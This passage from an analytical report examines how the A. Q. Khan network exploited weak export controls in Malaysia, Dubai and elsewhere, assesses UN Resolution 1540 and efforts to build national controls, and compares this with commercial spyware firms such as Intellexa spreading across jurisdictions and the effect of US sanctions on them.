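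Turkey and South Africa had formally accepted the controls that Malaysia lacked, yet workshops in both countries took on more sensitive work than SCOPE did. Membership in the control regime may even have helped the network because, as Albright and Hinderstein point out, companies in a member state could import from other members with almost no check on the final use. They conclude that the two countries had not adequately implemented their own laws.

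Blackford (2005), who studied the Malaysian and South African cases, lists six problems with the international system of nuclear export controls. They include a lack of universal rules, inconsistent implementation, missing enforcement and too little sharing of information. Any of the last three can affect a country with good laws.

Malaysia's weak law made the network's work easier. The police concluded that SCOPE had violated no Malaysian law, because the atomic energy act had no provision for such components. But a stricter law might not have stopped the shipments. When police showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysia's own nuclear experts, the experts could not say for certain that they were centrifuge parts, because other industries could use them too. A licensing officer looking at a declaration for oil and gas equipment would have had even less reason to object, unless someone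 had passed on intelligence about the buyer.

Tahir's ties to Malaysia and a suitable factory there help explain why the network picked it over other countries that also had no such law. According to the police, Tahir first planned to have the parts made in Turkey and changed his mind in 2001. He had married a Malaysian woman in 1998, held permanent residency, and sometimes went to Malaysia to look for business. The factory could do precision work and was willing to take the order, so he had little need to search for a country with laxer rules.

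This fits Salisbury's view that development and personal connections often matter as much as lax rules. He bases that view on a comparison of Khan's operation in Malaysia with Iranian and North Korean ones there. He also proposes what he calls a loose typology of how networks use third countries. Networks can transship goods through a country or re-export them, which means the goods formally enter its customs area and leave again. A network may also have a presence in the country, which he calls a "footprint", a term borrowed from business. Manufacturing there is more unusual, and he gives SCOPE and the Turkish workshops as examples.

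Malaysia served a different purpose in each of the three cases. Khan's network had goods made there. Iranian buyers used trading companies in Malaysia to approach sellers in Germany, Switzerland, Belgium, Japan and South Korea, who might have refused a customer in Tehran. North Korea both bought and sold through the country. In 2017, UN investigators reported on Glocom, which was a front for a North Korean arms business and had a web address ending in Malaysia's country code.

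Salisbury's evidence suggests that these networks had reasons beyond the law for choosing Malaysia. An American indictment of one Iranian network names an Iran Air flight, which suggests that a direct air link was useful. American officials went to Kuala Lumpur in 2009 to warn banks that North Korean arms companies held accounts there, so financial services were evidently part of the attraction. The North Korean business was still running in Malaysia several years after the country passed a comprehensive export-control law in 2010, although it may have survived because enforcement was poor.

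He concludes that using a third country for proliferation resembles ordinary sanctions busting, in which traders evade an embargo for profit. The two activities are distinct, but their hubs share characteristics.

His comparison is limited because all three networks chose Malaysia. The cases show what the networks found useful there, but not how many other countries they rejected or why, or whether Tahir would have gone elsewhere if Malaysian law had been stricter. The Libyan order was spread across members and non-members of the suppliers' group, which is better evidence that formal rules were not decisive in where parts were made.

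Dubai fits the usual explanation much better. Shipments through its free zone faced few meaningful controls, and most of the items found in Libya had travelled through Dubai, some more than once. Tahir's family business was also there, but so many unrelated smugglers used the port that it would probably have attracted the network without him.

Khan did not always need a commercial hub. Salisbury notes that transfers using a state's own resources tend to avoid such hubs, and Khan had some access to state resources as head of a state laboratory. Tahir said that uranium gas and complete centrifuges went by air directly from Pakistan to Libya. Dubai was important for goods that private companies made, because they needed a plausible customer on their paperwork.

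### What national laws achieved

The Dutch authorities had the first chance to stop Khan. Their intelligence service began watching him soon after he started work in 1972, and in October 1975 his employer moved him away from enrichment work as official concern grew. He left the Netherlands two months later. Laufer also reports that American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, because they wanted to see what he would do.

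In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of nuclear espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison. He won an appeal two years later because he had never received a proper summons. Prosecutors then dropped the case, since they could not serve him a summons in Pakistan or recover the documents he had taken. Dutch law covered his conduct and a court was willing to apply it, but the Netherlands could not enforce it against him while he was in Pakistan.

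Export controls in the supplier states had more effect, though it is hard to say how much. Pakistan bought its components largely from European firms in the 1970s. By the time of the Libyan order, the network was having many finished parts made in Turkey, Malaysia and South Africa, while European firms supplied machine tools, materials and subcomponents. Tighter European controls seem to have pushed the manufacturing elsewhere. European governments had begun to close gaps in their rules, and RUSI notes that Iran and North Korea adopted Khan's old buying methods during that time. But precision manufacturing had also spread to many more countries since the 1970s, and the network might have used the new factories anyway. Arms Control Wonk (2010) concludes that it is too late to concentrate on countries like the Netherlands, Germany and Japan.

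Even if controls only moved the work elsewhere, they may have made it harder. The newer centrifuge depends on a rotor of special steel, and the network had trouble finding anyone to make it. Tradefin tried and failed, and the police said SCOPE did not have the ability. Until someone could make the rotors, Libya would have had hundreds of thousands of the easier parts but no working centrifuge. Albright and Hinderstein still thought the network could have assembled the plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed it.

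Pakistan's own export rules had almost no effect on Khan. Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* describes regulations from 1998 to 2000 that automatically exempted agencies under the Ministry of Defence and let an official waive the rules for any enterprise. Khan apparently did not use these loopholes. An aide to President Pervez Musharraf said Khan had "a complete blank check" and could go anywhere and buy anything. In 1999 the government published an advertisement about nuclear export procedures that listed gas centrifuges among the equipment for sale.

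Musharraf forced Khan into retirement in March 2001 and later admitted that suspicions about proliferation were a critical factor. The Libyan order continued, and Laufer dates Tahir's contract with SCOPE to that December. Removing Khan from the laboratory did little to stop production in workshops elsewhere.

Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him and kept him under house arrest. Foreign investigators could send him written questions but could not interview him. Pakistan later passed a law punishing illegal nuclear exports with up to 14 years in prison, but its foreign minister said the law would not apply retroactively. Pakistan detained many of Khan's associates and, by early 2005, had prosecuted none of them.

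South African police detained Johan Meyer of Tradefin in September 2004, and he admitted knowing that his equipment was for an enrichment plant. His testimony led to charges against others, including Gerhard Wisser, a German businessman. Germany arrested Urs Tinner that October, and Switzerland arrested Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, in November. Malaysia detained Tahir but had announced no charges by early 2005.

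The sentences were fairly light. A South African court gave Wisser a suspended sentence in 2007 after he pleaded guilty, and a German court sentenced Lerch to five and a half years in 2008. In 2012 a Swiss court convicted Urs Tinner, his brother and their father, but none had to return to prison. Albright (2006) estimated that about 50 people were active in the network, so most of them probably never faced a court.

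One reason was that the evidence was spread across many countries. Albright and Hinderstein found that prosecutors sometimes did not know what had been discovered about their own citizens by investigators elsewhere. Investigations also started slowly, which gave suspects time to destroy records. Albright urged the United States to give Swiss prosecutors more help in his 2006 oral testimony to Congress, *Statement of Mr. David Albright*.

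### How the network came apart

American intelligence agencies had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000 and eventually had informants inside it. They could therefore do what licensing officers had not been able to do and identify five containers whose paperwork showed an ordinary industrial cargo.

Watching the network longer brought better information but also gave the network more time to operate. All four of SCOPE's consignments had reached Dubai before the seizure, which recovered only the fourth. The decision not to arrest Khan in the Netherlands had been a similar gamble that failed because the same services later missed his change from buyer to seller. Albright and Hinderstein also blame Washington for repeatedly putting other priorities ahead of stopping him, despite evidence of his help to Iran and his offer to Iraq.

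The BBC China's diversion to Taranto mattered legally because states have limited power to stop foreign ships on the high seas. BASIC's *Khan and PSI* discusses this difficulty in connection with the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led arrangement for intercepting weapons-related cargo. Once the ship's owners had agreed to divert it to the Italian port, Italy could act on its own territory. A ship whose owners supported the smugglers, or whose flag state objected, would have been harder to stop.

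The interception was also incomplete. The BBC China was also carrying centrifuge parts from Turkey, which officials at Taranto did not remove, and these reached Libya in March 2004. Tahir claimed that two weeks after the seizure he sent another load of Turkish electrical equipment through Dubai without trouble. If he was telling the truth, the network could still ship through Dubai after the seizure.

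When Libya disclosed its programme, it revealed much that the seizure had missed. The cargo gave American and British negotiators physical proof that they could show without revealing their informants, and it made it harder for Muammar Qaddafi to deny the programme or bargain over it. He publicly renounced his weapons programmes in December 2003. Libya was already negotiating before the seizure, so the seizure cannot be called the cause of this decision. According to a statement at a U.S. Congress hearing in 2004, it "helped initiate these revelations".

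Libya then let inspectors into its weapons sites and handed over equipment and documents, which identified workshops and suppliers elsewhere. When the Turkish parts arrived, Qaddafi reported them himself. American officials could press Pakistan with evidence that was about to become public. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, recalled telling Musharraf in early 2004 that within weeks Washington would reveal what it knew. Khan was in custody soon afterwards.

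Analysts still disagree about how much danger this removed. Albright and Hinderstein think Iran probably could not have enriched uranium with centrifuges without the network. RUSI cites reasons for doubt: some of Khan's merchandise was so poor that he had to replace it, Libya left much of its equipment in the packing crates, and a determined state may be able to develop centrifuges without such a supplier. Libya's experience suggests that hardware is of limited use to a country without the engineers to run it. Iran had engineers, and after receiving drawings and samples in the late 1980s, it developed at least ten models of centrifuge.

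The drawings may have outlasted the rest of the network's business. The network had what Albright and Hinderstein call a virtual library of designs and manufacturing manuals, which was easy to copy and hide, and they feared that these files could become the core of another network. Customs officers can inspect a shipping container, but they have no comparable way to find out who kept a copy of a file.

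## UN Security Council Resolution 1540: helping states build controls

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, less than three months after A. Q. Khan confessed on television. That February, Malaysian police had concluded that SCOPE broke no Malaysian law by making centrifuge parts. The resolution obliges every state to have laws that would cover such a case. If every state passed and enforced them, smugglers would have no lax country to operate from.

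*The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, traces the resolution to two worries. After the attacks of September 2001, governments feared that terrorists would obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They had also noticed that private manufacturers, shippers and brokers were increasingly supplying states that wanted such weapons. The existing treaties differed in membership and provisions, and the Proliferation Security Initiative was voluntary and open only by invitation.

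### What every state has to do

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all UN members, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it. According to Conroy's *Keeping Up with the Neighbors* (2016), a research paper for the US Air War College, the Council had used this power against a general type of threat only once before, in a resolution on terrorism after the 2001 attacks. India objected that the Council was taking on "new and wider powers of legislation" and asked who would monitor the monitors.

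Resolution 1540 requires states to refrain from supporting any non-state actor that tries to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. States must also make it a crime at home for non-state actors to do any of these things. Japan had no ban on possessing sarin until after the Tokyo attack, and the resolution now requires every state to have one. States must also secure the materials that go into these weapons, account for them, and control their movement across borders.

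*All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)*, from the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), explains states' border and export duties. A state must police smuggling and brokering. Its export rules must cover transit, transshipment, re-export, the financing and transport of a deal, and the end user, and it must punish violations. Khan's network exploited gaps in almost all of these controls in Dubai.

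The resolution does not, however, specify which goods governments must control, and it calls for "appropriate" and "effective" measures without defining either word. The UN hoped it would lead to standard export controls, but the Stimson Center reports that many states prefer shorter control lists that reflect their own industries. Two countries can therefore both claim to comply even if only one requires a licence for a particular machine tool, and a buyer can still get the tool from the other without one.

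### How the committee tracks progress and arranges help

A committee of the Council's 15 members, supported by a Group of Experts, oversees the resolution. The committee keeps a table for each state, called a matrix, that breaks the duties into separate measures. UNICRI lists 16 entries for borders and exports alone, including an export-control law, a licensing authority, a list of controlled goods, a catch-all clause and checks on end users. Another entry covers intangible transfers of technology, such as drawings sent by email.

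A government can satisfy most of these entries with a statute, an office or a published list. A full set of entries would not show whether the licensing office has ever refused an application or a prosecutor has ever used the law.

The counts that the 1540 Committee publicises most are even cruder. Most of those below come from its *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (November 2025). The number of contact points comes from *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

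| Measure | Latest figure | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| First national reports | 185 of 193 states | A government has described its measures or plans at least once |
| National points of contact | 157 states | A government has named someone to deal with the committee |
| Voluntary action plans | 48 plans from 39 states | A government has set out what it intends to do |
| Offers of assistance | 46 states and 20 organisations | A provider appears on the committee's website |
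| New requests for assistance | 5 in 2025, by November | A government has asked for help through the committee |

About 96% of states have reported, but far fewer have done what the resolution requires. *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019), a doctoral dissertation at George Mason University, used data through 2015 and found that states worldwide had implemented fewer than half of the obligations that the committee tracks. The committee must complete a new comprehensive review by December 2027 and asked states to send updated information for their matrices by the end of May 2026.

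A state that wants help sends the committee a request, and the committee tries to match it with a provider. In November 2024 the committee approved changes meant to make this faster. With 66 providers listed online and five new requests in most of a year, there seems to be no shortage of offers, although a listed provider may have little money to give.

Much of the help is arranged outside this matching system. In February 2026, India and UNODA trained more than 20 officials from nine countries in trade controls at India's customs academy. In April, more than 40 officials and other participants from nearly 20 Costa Rican ministries and institutions worked on a national plan at a German-funded workshop.

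The 1540 Committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts in March 2026, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. The experts' proposals go ahead only if no committee member objects. The United States wants looser supervision of the experts, while Russia insists on strict direction. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. UNODA's regional coordinators offer a partial way around such vetoes.

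### The argument for capacity building

Some states still do not meet the duties that Resolution 1540 imposed in 2004. Restating those duties is unlikely to achieve much if a government has nobody who can draft the laws or recognise controlled goods, which is the argument for capacity building.

Recognising the goods takes skills that a law cannot provide. Malaysia's own nuclear experts, for example, were unsure about SCOPE's parts. Training can help somewhat, especially when it comes with intelligence about suspicious buyers.

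Joint training also lets officials from different countries get to know one another, which makes them more likely to warn each other when they refuse a buyer. In the invented example with 20 countries, such warnings hindered the buyer far more than a perfect ban in one country did. At a forum in Manila in March 2026, Southeast Asian officials considered how to use their treaty on mutual legal assistance to investigate and prosecute export-control offences that cross borders.

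Assistance can also serve a government's other goals. The Stimson Center calls help with clear development benefits a promising approach. A better customs service may collect more revenue and clear legal cargo faster, and a finance minister in a poor country probably cares more about these benefits than about nonproliferation.

How far the argument holds depends on why states fail to comply. According to the managerial theory, which the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes helped to develop in the 1990s, most governments intend to meet their obligations but fall short because the rules are unclear, they lack staff and money, or they need more time. If so, training and clear guidance should raise compliance. According to the enforcement theory, governments comply when they expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. In that case, a port whose income depends on fast transshipment without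 scrutiny would accept the training but change little, unless someone penalized lax controls or rewarded strict ones.

The resolution's history gives some support to the managerial theory's point about unclear rules. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider writing a technical guide to implementation. The committee approved its first one, on export controls, in 2025. During those 14 years, governments willing to comply had no official guide to what an adequate export-control system looks like.

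### What the statistical studies found

The George Mason dissertation tests the two theories more broadly, using a database of how far every UN member had implemented the resolution from 2006 to 2015 and regressions that compare countries with one another and over time. Implementation was higher in countries with more economic capacity, more foreign aid and more activity by non-governmental organisations. It was also higher where governments had political will and security interests at stake, and in countries that belonged to export-control groups and nonproliferation treaties. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement also had higher implementation, which is surprising given India's objections in 2004.

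The dissertation concludes that both theories have support and that combining help and incentives should work better than either alone. This is sensible, but the correlation with foreign aid, which matters most to the case for capacity building, fits both theories equally well. Aid may pay for staff and equipment a government lacked, or it may be a reward the government would lose by refusing to cooperate. Donors may also choose countries that were already making progress, which the correlation cannot rule out.

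A further analysis looked at the countries that matter most for proliferation, including those with weapons materials, those suspected of developing weapons, and transshipment hubs. These countries had implemented a larger share of the obligations relevant to them than the world as a whole. The dissertation's inference that the world is safer than in 2004 goes too far. The data begin two years after the resolution, so they cannot show how many of these controls predate it. Many countries with nuclear or chemical industries would have had such laws anyway. Laws are also only one of the things needed to catch smugglers.

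Conroy tested the narrower idea that countries with a strong rule of law at home also keep their international obligations. He measured nuclear-security compliance with the Nuclear Threat Initiative's index for 2012 and 2014, which scores 176 countries from 0 to 100, and used the index's component on Resolution 1540 as a separate outcome. He measured the rule of law by the share of a country's money held in forms such as savings deposits instead of cash or current accounts, because people who trust the courts to enforce contracts are more willing to leave their money with a bank.

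A country where 80% of money took such forms would score about four points higher on the overall index than one where 50% did. For the Resolution 1540 component, Conroy found no statistically significant effect and concluded that a state can accept the general norm without carrying out the specific rules.

The estimates are too imprecise to establish that contrast. If the share of such money rose from zero to 100%, the overall score would rise by an estimated 13.1 points and the 1540 score by 4.4. But the 95% confidence interval for the 1540 estimate runs from −7.5 to 16.4, so the effect on the 1540 score could be as large as the effect on the overall score. The measure of trust is also rough, because people need some trust in banks to use a current account too.

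Conroy found that countries resemble their neighbours. A country's score was about one point higher for each extra point in the regional average. But that average appears to include the country itself. If so, a simple regression gives a slope of exactly one even if neighbours have no influence on each other, because the scores in a region must average out to the regional average. The George Mason dissertation also found that implementation spreads geographically, and it recommends working through regional organisations. However, neighbours often have similar incomes and the same donors, so they may adopt laws around the same time without copying one another.

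Political competition had a statistically clear but tiny association with compliance in Conroy's data. Going from the most repressive to the most competitive category added only about one point out of 100.

Together, the two studies make it likely that both means and motives matter, but neither can show what would happen if a donor sent another team of customs trainers to a particular country.

### Why Malaysia passed its law in 2010

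Malaysia adopted comprehensive export controls in 2010, six years after the exposure of SCOPE. It had little security to gain from them, since anyone buying Malaysian centrifuge parts was unlikely to use them against Malaysia, and it risked losing trade to neighbours that required less paperwork. Interviews with Malaysian officials and members of civil society in 2018 suggest that Malaysia acted mainly because outsiders, especially the United States, offered political and economic benefits in return, and because its leadership changed.

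Political scientists call such benefits side payments because they come from a different policy area than the government's concession. The order of events helps distinguish them from the other possible causes.

Damage to Malaysia's reputation was greatest in early 2004, when President Bush named the country in a speech about the Khan network and the Malaysian government protested. Resolution 1540 created a binding international duty that April, but Malaysia took six years to pass a comprehensive law. Legislation takes time, but a government that considered the matter urgent would probably have moved faster, so neither embarrassment nor legal duty seems to have been enough. The resolution may still have helped by giving Malaysia and the United States an agreed standard, so that a new law did not look like a purely American demand.

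American officials urged Malaysia in February 2004 to tighten its controls. Malaysia made a limited concession that year by joining an American programme that placed US customs officers at a Malaysian port, but it did not pass a general export-control law.

In 2009, Najib Razak, who had spoken warmly of defence cooperation with the United States, became Malaysia's prime minister, and President Obama made nuclear security a prominent part of his foreign policy. In April 2010, the month of his first Nuclear Security Summit, Obama congratulated Najib on his stance on weapons of mass destruction. The law had offered Malaysia few benefits of its own, but it now came with better relations with Washington and the prospect of economic gains.

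Officials worried that the law's licensing requirements would slow exports, but closer ties with the United States seemed likely to make up for the loss. This kind of exchange is much more explicit in the later trade agreement that requires Malaysia to mirror American export controls.

Technical assistance explains the timing least well. Foreign experts can help a ministry draft a law and train licensing staff, and a country setting up its first licensing system would probably need them. But Malaysia was a middle-income country with a functioning civil service, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to have delayed it for six years. The case fits the enforcement theory better than the managerial one, though rewards seem to have mattered more than threats.

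This is one case, and officials recalling a decision eight years later may give too much credit to leaders and too little to slow changes in what governments consider normal. The side payments also had limited effect, since the new law did not stop North Korea's arms business in Malaysia. Rewards are more likely to get laws passed than enforced, because a foreign government can easily see whether a parliament has passed a law but not how carefully customs officers apply it.

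### Objections to relying on assistance

Resolution 1540 gives poor countries expensive duties without guaranteed funding. A small island state has to meet the same general obligations as Germany, on top of overlapping demands from treaties and other UN resolutions. A trust fund exists, but it depends on voluntary contributions, and UNODA describes the funding environment as "increasingly constrained and competitive".

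The resolution formally treats all its duties as equally important, which makes the shortage worse. The committee's experts have no mandate to tell a state which of its gaps is most dangerous, or to approach a state that has not asked for help. The Stimson Center observes that states set priorities by what they already care about and where help is easiest to get. Concentrating on high-risk countries first, as the dissertation proposes, would be a better use of scarce money. However, a government labeled high-risk might well resent it, and one objection in the committee could block the proposal.

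Even the basic network of national points of contact is weak. A 2020 survey reached 105 of the 123 contacts that existed then, and 34 replied. Many of those had difficulty with reporting or were unsure of their role. The number of contacts has since risen to 157, but this does not necessarily mean that they understand what they are supposed to do.

States can also adopt controls on paper without enforcing them, as the Turkish and South African workshops in Khan's network showed. Officials at a Japanese–Philippine forum in March 2026 stressed that licensing procedures and control lists are no longer enough to judge a system, and that practice matters equally. By then six of ASEAN's 11 members had passed export-control laws, which was real progress over a decade, but five still had not, 22 years after the resolution.

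Private companies can partly make up for this weakness. The logistics group DHL told UN officials in March 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and European sanctions lists under group-wide policies. It operates in more than 220 countries and territories, including many with weak customs services. But this screening mainly catches people who are already known, because a smuggler can use a less careful carrier or a company name that isn't on any list, as Khan's network did.

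Assistance helps least when a government does not want to comply. Pakistan already had people who could recognise a centrifuge when Khan was selling them abroad. The resolution has no enforcement mechanism of its own, so the Council would have to agree on separate action against a state that ignored it. Such agreement is hard to imagine in most cases when the United States and Russia cannot agree on where the committee's experts may travel.

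### American enforcement abroad

The United States pursues foreign traders such as David Levick and Karl Lee itself, without waiting for other states to comply with Resolution 1540. Arnold and Salisbury (2019) argue in *Going it Alone* that it does this increasingly often because states have implemented the resolution unevenly, smuggling networks adapt quickly, and American authorities have gradually taken a broader view of their own jurisdiction. They find that such enforcement can disrupt networks that hide in other countries, but also gives those countries less reason to implement the resolution.

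This could happen in at least two ways. A government may leave an expensive and politically awkward job to American prosecutors, who will apparently do it anyway. It may also come to see export controls as an instrument of American foreign policy, which makes them harder to defend at home. If either effect is strong, American enforcement perpetuates the weakness that led to it, because fewer local controls mean more cases for American prosecutors.

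The claim about disruption is convincing within limits. American prosecutors convicted Nicholas Kaiga but could not reach Karl Lee in China. American enforcement works best against people who travel, use dollars or keep assets within American reach, and careful smugglers can learn to avoid all three.

It is harder to establish whether American action discourages other governments from building their own controls. It could have the opposite effect, because a government whose companies keep appearing on sanctions lists might prefer to license and police them itself. Malaysia's experience suggests that the form of pressure matters, since public accusations achieved less there than the promise of benefits. But the accusations may have made Malaysia more receptive to that promise, and evidence from one country cannot settle the question. It would help to compare how quickly countries filled the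 gaps in their matrices before and after American prosecutors charged someone there.

Even if Arnold and Salisbury are right about the side effects, that is not enough reason for the United States to stop. A training programme that might produce results in five years is no substitute for an indictment or a seizure when centrifuge parts are about to leave a port where nobody will inspect them. The damage to cooperation is a reason for Washington to involve local authorities when it can trust them, and to let them bring the case if they can.

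A more ambitious solution would give such prosecutions an agreed legal basis. Colangelo's *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction over Dual Use Nuclear Commodity Smuggling and International Law* examines how national law, treaties and customary law could establish universal jurisdiction over this trade, so that any country could prosecute a smuggler wherever he had acted. Other governments would then find it harder to object that Washington was imposing its own rules on them. Prosecution would still require the smuggler to be in a country whose police were willing to arrest him.

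## Spyware companies that spread across borders

Spyware companies sell mainly to police forces and intelligence services, so a government that ought to restrain a seller may also be its customer. A spyware company can sometimes obtain a licence, whereas Khan's suppliers had to mislead or avoid licensing officers.

The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) defines spyware as malicious software that gives someone unauthorised remote access to an internet-connected device, for surveillance or to extract data. Commercial spyware is spyware that companies sell, rather than tools a state builds for itself. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. Predator, from a group of companies called Intellexa, lets a customer see everything that happens on a phone and switch on its microphone and camera.

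Spyware is dual-use. Governments use it against organised crime, but many have also used it against journalists, activists and opposition politicians. At least 80 countries had bought it from companies by 2023, according to a British count that the Atlantic Council cites. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) gives a newer British estimate of about 100 countries, but that figure covers a wider range of products and services, including hackers for hire.

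### What sellers and buyers gain from a choice of countries

A company registered inside the European Union can sell more easily to EU governments, and NSO alone has sold to 14 of the 27. A branch in a country with looser laws may be able to export what the parent company could not. The Atlantic Council adds that cross-border dealings between companies in the same group can pass as internal business, which makes them harder for regulators to track.

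Many governments buy spyware because they lack the staff to build it. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a study of the trade's middlemen based partly on interviews with them, also describes "stepping stone" countries, where permissive trade rules help spyware move across regulatory borders. A government turned down by one vendor can therefore try a vendor elsewhere, or a reseller. Buying through a reseller also makes the purchase easier to deny later.

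Export controls are supposed to limit spyware companies' choice of jurisdiction. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries agree on a list of arms and dual-use goods to control, added "intrusion software" in 2013. Security researchers, who handle similar code when they look for flaws, objected to the wording, and the members eventually revised it. The arrangement is not legally binding. Members usually copy the list into national law and require a licence for exports, but each government decides for itself whether to grant one.

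Putting spyware on a control list only helps if the licensing government is willing to refuse exports. Italy and Greece apply the same EU regulation on dual-use exports but reached opposite decisions. In 2016, a year after a leak exposed the business of the Italian spyware company Hacking Team, Italy revoked its export licence. The company survived, and a Swiss-based investor bought it in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. In Greece, a committee of the European Parliament concluded that the government had facilitated the export of Predator spyware, which the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia, then abused.

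### The Atlantic Council's map of the market

The Atlantic Council's researchers started with companies that the press and groups such as Amnesty International and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had already exposed. They then searched company registers and commercial databases for subsidiaries, suppliers, investors and directors. They counted a company as a vendor if it advertised spyware, if journalists or researchers described it as selling spyware, or if court records or leaks showed that it did. They required at least two open sources for each entity.

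The first edition covered 435 entities in 42 countries from 1992 to 2023. Only 49 of them were vendors, while 179 were individual people and 95 were investors.

The second edition, *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), extended the data to 2024 and counted 561 entities in 46 countries. The 29% rise is a poor measure of market growth, because only 43 of the 130 added entities were new in 2024 and the rest were older ones that the first edition had missed. Only four of the 130 were vendors. The dataset also counts an existing company as active in 2024 if there was no evidence either way, so it probably overstates how many companies survive.

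The dataset is more informative about how the companies organise themselves. Just over half of the entities in the first edition belonged to clusters around Israeli or Indian vendors, and another 14% to clusters around Italian ones. The Atlantic Council identifies a trend of "strategic jurisdiction hopping", in which vendors set up subsidiaries, branches and partners across legal borders. These structures alone do not show motive, because company registers do not record why someone chose a country, and ordinary multinationals have foreign subsidiaries too. The best evidence of motive comes from leaks and lawsuits about a few companies.

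Hacking Team is an exception to the trend. Its founders kept the company in Italy, with mostly Italian investors, and it reportedly sold spyware to Ecuador, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. The earlier cost comparison suggests it had little reason to move while Italy licensed its exports.

Only seven of the 49 vendors in the dataset's first edition (about 14%) had changed their name, compared with about a third of holding companies. The Israeli vendor Candiru is unusual in having changed its name four times in nine years, and is now Saito Tech. The parent of Appin Security Group, an Indian company in the dataset, eventually became Sunkissed Organic Farms. A new name may mislead a bank or investor that checks only the current one, but the United States also listed Candiru's older names when it blacklisted the company in 2021.

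Resellers are probably the largest gap. The first edition identified two, and the second found ten in Mexico alone. Those ten had been in business since at least 2011 and had sold Pegasus to government buyers there, apparently under contracts that disguised both the product and NSO's part in the sale. Researchers learned of them through hacked files and documents that later Mexican governments released, so other countries may have just as many resellers that have not been exposed. One deal can also involve several middlemen. Roberts and colleagues explain that a broker typically sells a single component, such as a way of exploiting a software flaw, and may sell it to another broker, while a reseller bundles a finished product with training and support.

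Uneven public records also skew the dataset. Czechia and the United Kingdom publish a company's full history, including past names and officers. Israel, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the British Virgin Islands publish little or nothing. The dataset is therefore probably least complete for the places where a company would go to avoid attention. It leaves out unregistered businesses and state-built spyware, and it does not record how customers use what they buy.

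### Intellexa's companies

Tal Dilian, a former commander of an Israeli intelligence unit, formed Intellexa in 2018. The group combined Cytrox, which had developed the Predator spyware, with a company that intercepted Wi-Fi signals and another that analysed data from infected phones. Together they could offer a government a complete surveillance package. The companies were in different countries, and the United States took action against them at different times.

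| Place | What the group had there | What the location offered | First American measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Macedonia | Cytrox AD | Development of Predator | Trade listing, July 2023 |
| Greece | Intellexa S.A. | An operating base in Athens and help with exports | Trade listing, July 2023 |
| Ireland | Intellexa Limited | A company registered in the EU | Trade listing, July 2023 |
| Hungary | Cytrox Holdings | A holding company registered in the EU | Trade listing, July 2023 |
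| Cyprus | A business hub | Access to the European market and specialists in setting up companies | Sanctions on a Cyprus-based director, September 2024 |
| British Virgin Islands | Aliada Group | A channel for payments and a secretive company register | Sanctions, September 2024 |

Cyprus's role became public in 2023, when the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported on 3.6 million leaked files, most of them from Cypriot financial firms. The files showed how Dilian and his business partner Sara Hamou, a specialist in offshore companies, ran the enterprise from the island. The purpose of the Irish and Hungarian companies is less clear, but they at least put more layers between Predator's developers and its owners.

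Four of the six places are in the EU, so Intellexa was hardly looking for a region without rules. EU members share the same export rules, but national governments issue the licences and investigate abuses. A group with companies in several member states can deal with whichever government is most accommodating. Khan's network had a similar advantage in Turkey and South Africa.

QuaDream, another Israeli company, used Cyprus in a simpler way. Former NSO employees helped to found it in 2016, and a year later it set up a Cypriot company called InReach. By 2020 the two companies had fallen out and were suing each other, so operating through a foreign partner created problems of its own. QuaDream told the court that InReach's sole purpose was to promote QuaDream's products within the EU. In April 2023 Citizen Lab and Microsoft published details of QuaDream's spyware. Within days the company was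 reported to be shutting down, although regulators had not forced it to close and it remained on the Israeli company register.

### What American sanctions did to Intellexa

In July 2023 the US Commerce Department put four Intellexa companies on its Entity List, so exports to them required special licences. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Dilian, Hamou and five companies. That September it sanctioned five more people and the Aliada Group, which had allegedly enabled transactions worth tens of millions of dollars.

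Intellexa kept selling its Predator spyware after the first sanctions in March 2024. That May, someone used Predator to hack the phone of Teixeira Cândido, a prominent Angolan journalist. By September, researchers studying the servers and web domains that operators use to run Predator had found signs of likely new customers in Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Madagascar and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*. American officials also said at the time that sales had continued.

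Recorded Future, the security company that owns The Record, found that use of Predator seemed to have slowed in 2025 but continued in Iraq and probably in Pakistan. A group of servers linked to Mozambique was active until at least late June. The slowdown may be smaller than it appears, because the operators had changed how they named their domains, which makes the servers harder to find. Amnesty International found that someone had targeted a Pakistani human rights lawyer with Predator that summer.

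On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed Hamou, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi from the sanctions list but kept Dilian on it. Harpaz had been a senior executive, and Gambazzi owned a company that processed payments for the group. The Treasury did not immediately explain the decision, and it was unclear whether the three still worked for Intellexa. If they had left, removing them could be a sensible reward. Access Now, a digital rights group, asked for evidence that they had left.

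The sanctions did not stop Intellexa's business, but they may have made it harder for the company to find banks and suppliers. Nobody knows how many customers it would have had without them. If the sanctions caused the slowdown in 2025, they took about a year to do so. Repeated exposure by researchers could equally have been responsible, since a customer who buys spyware for secret surveillance will not want its servers to appear in a public report.

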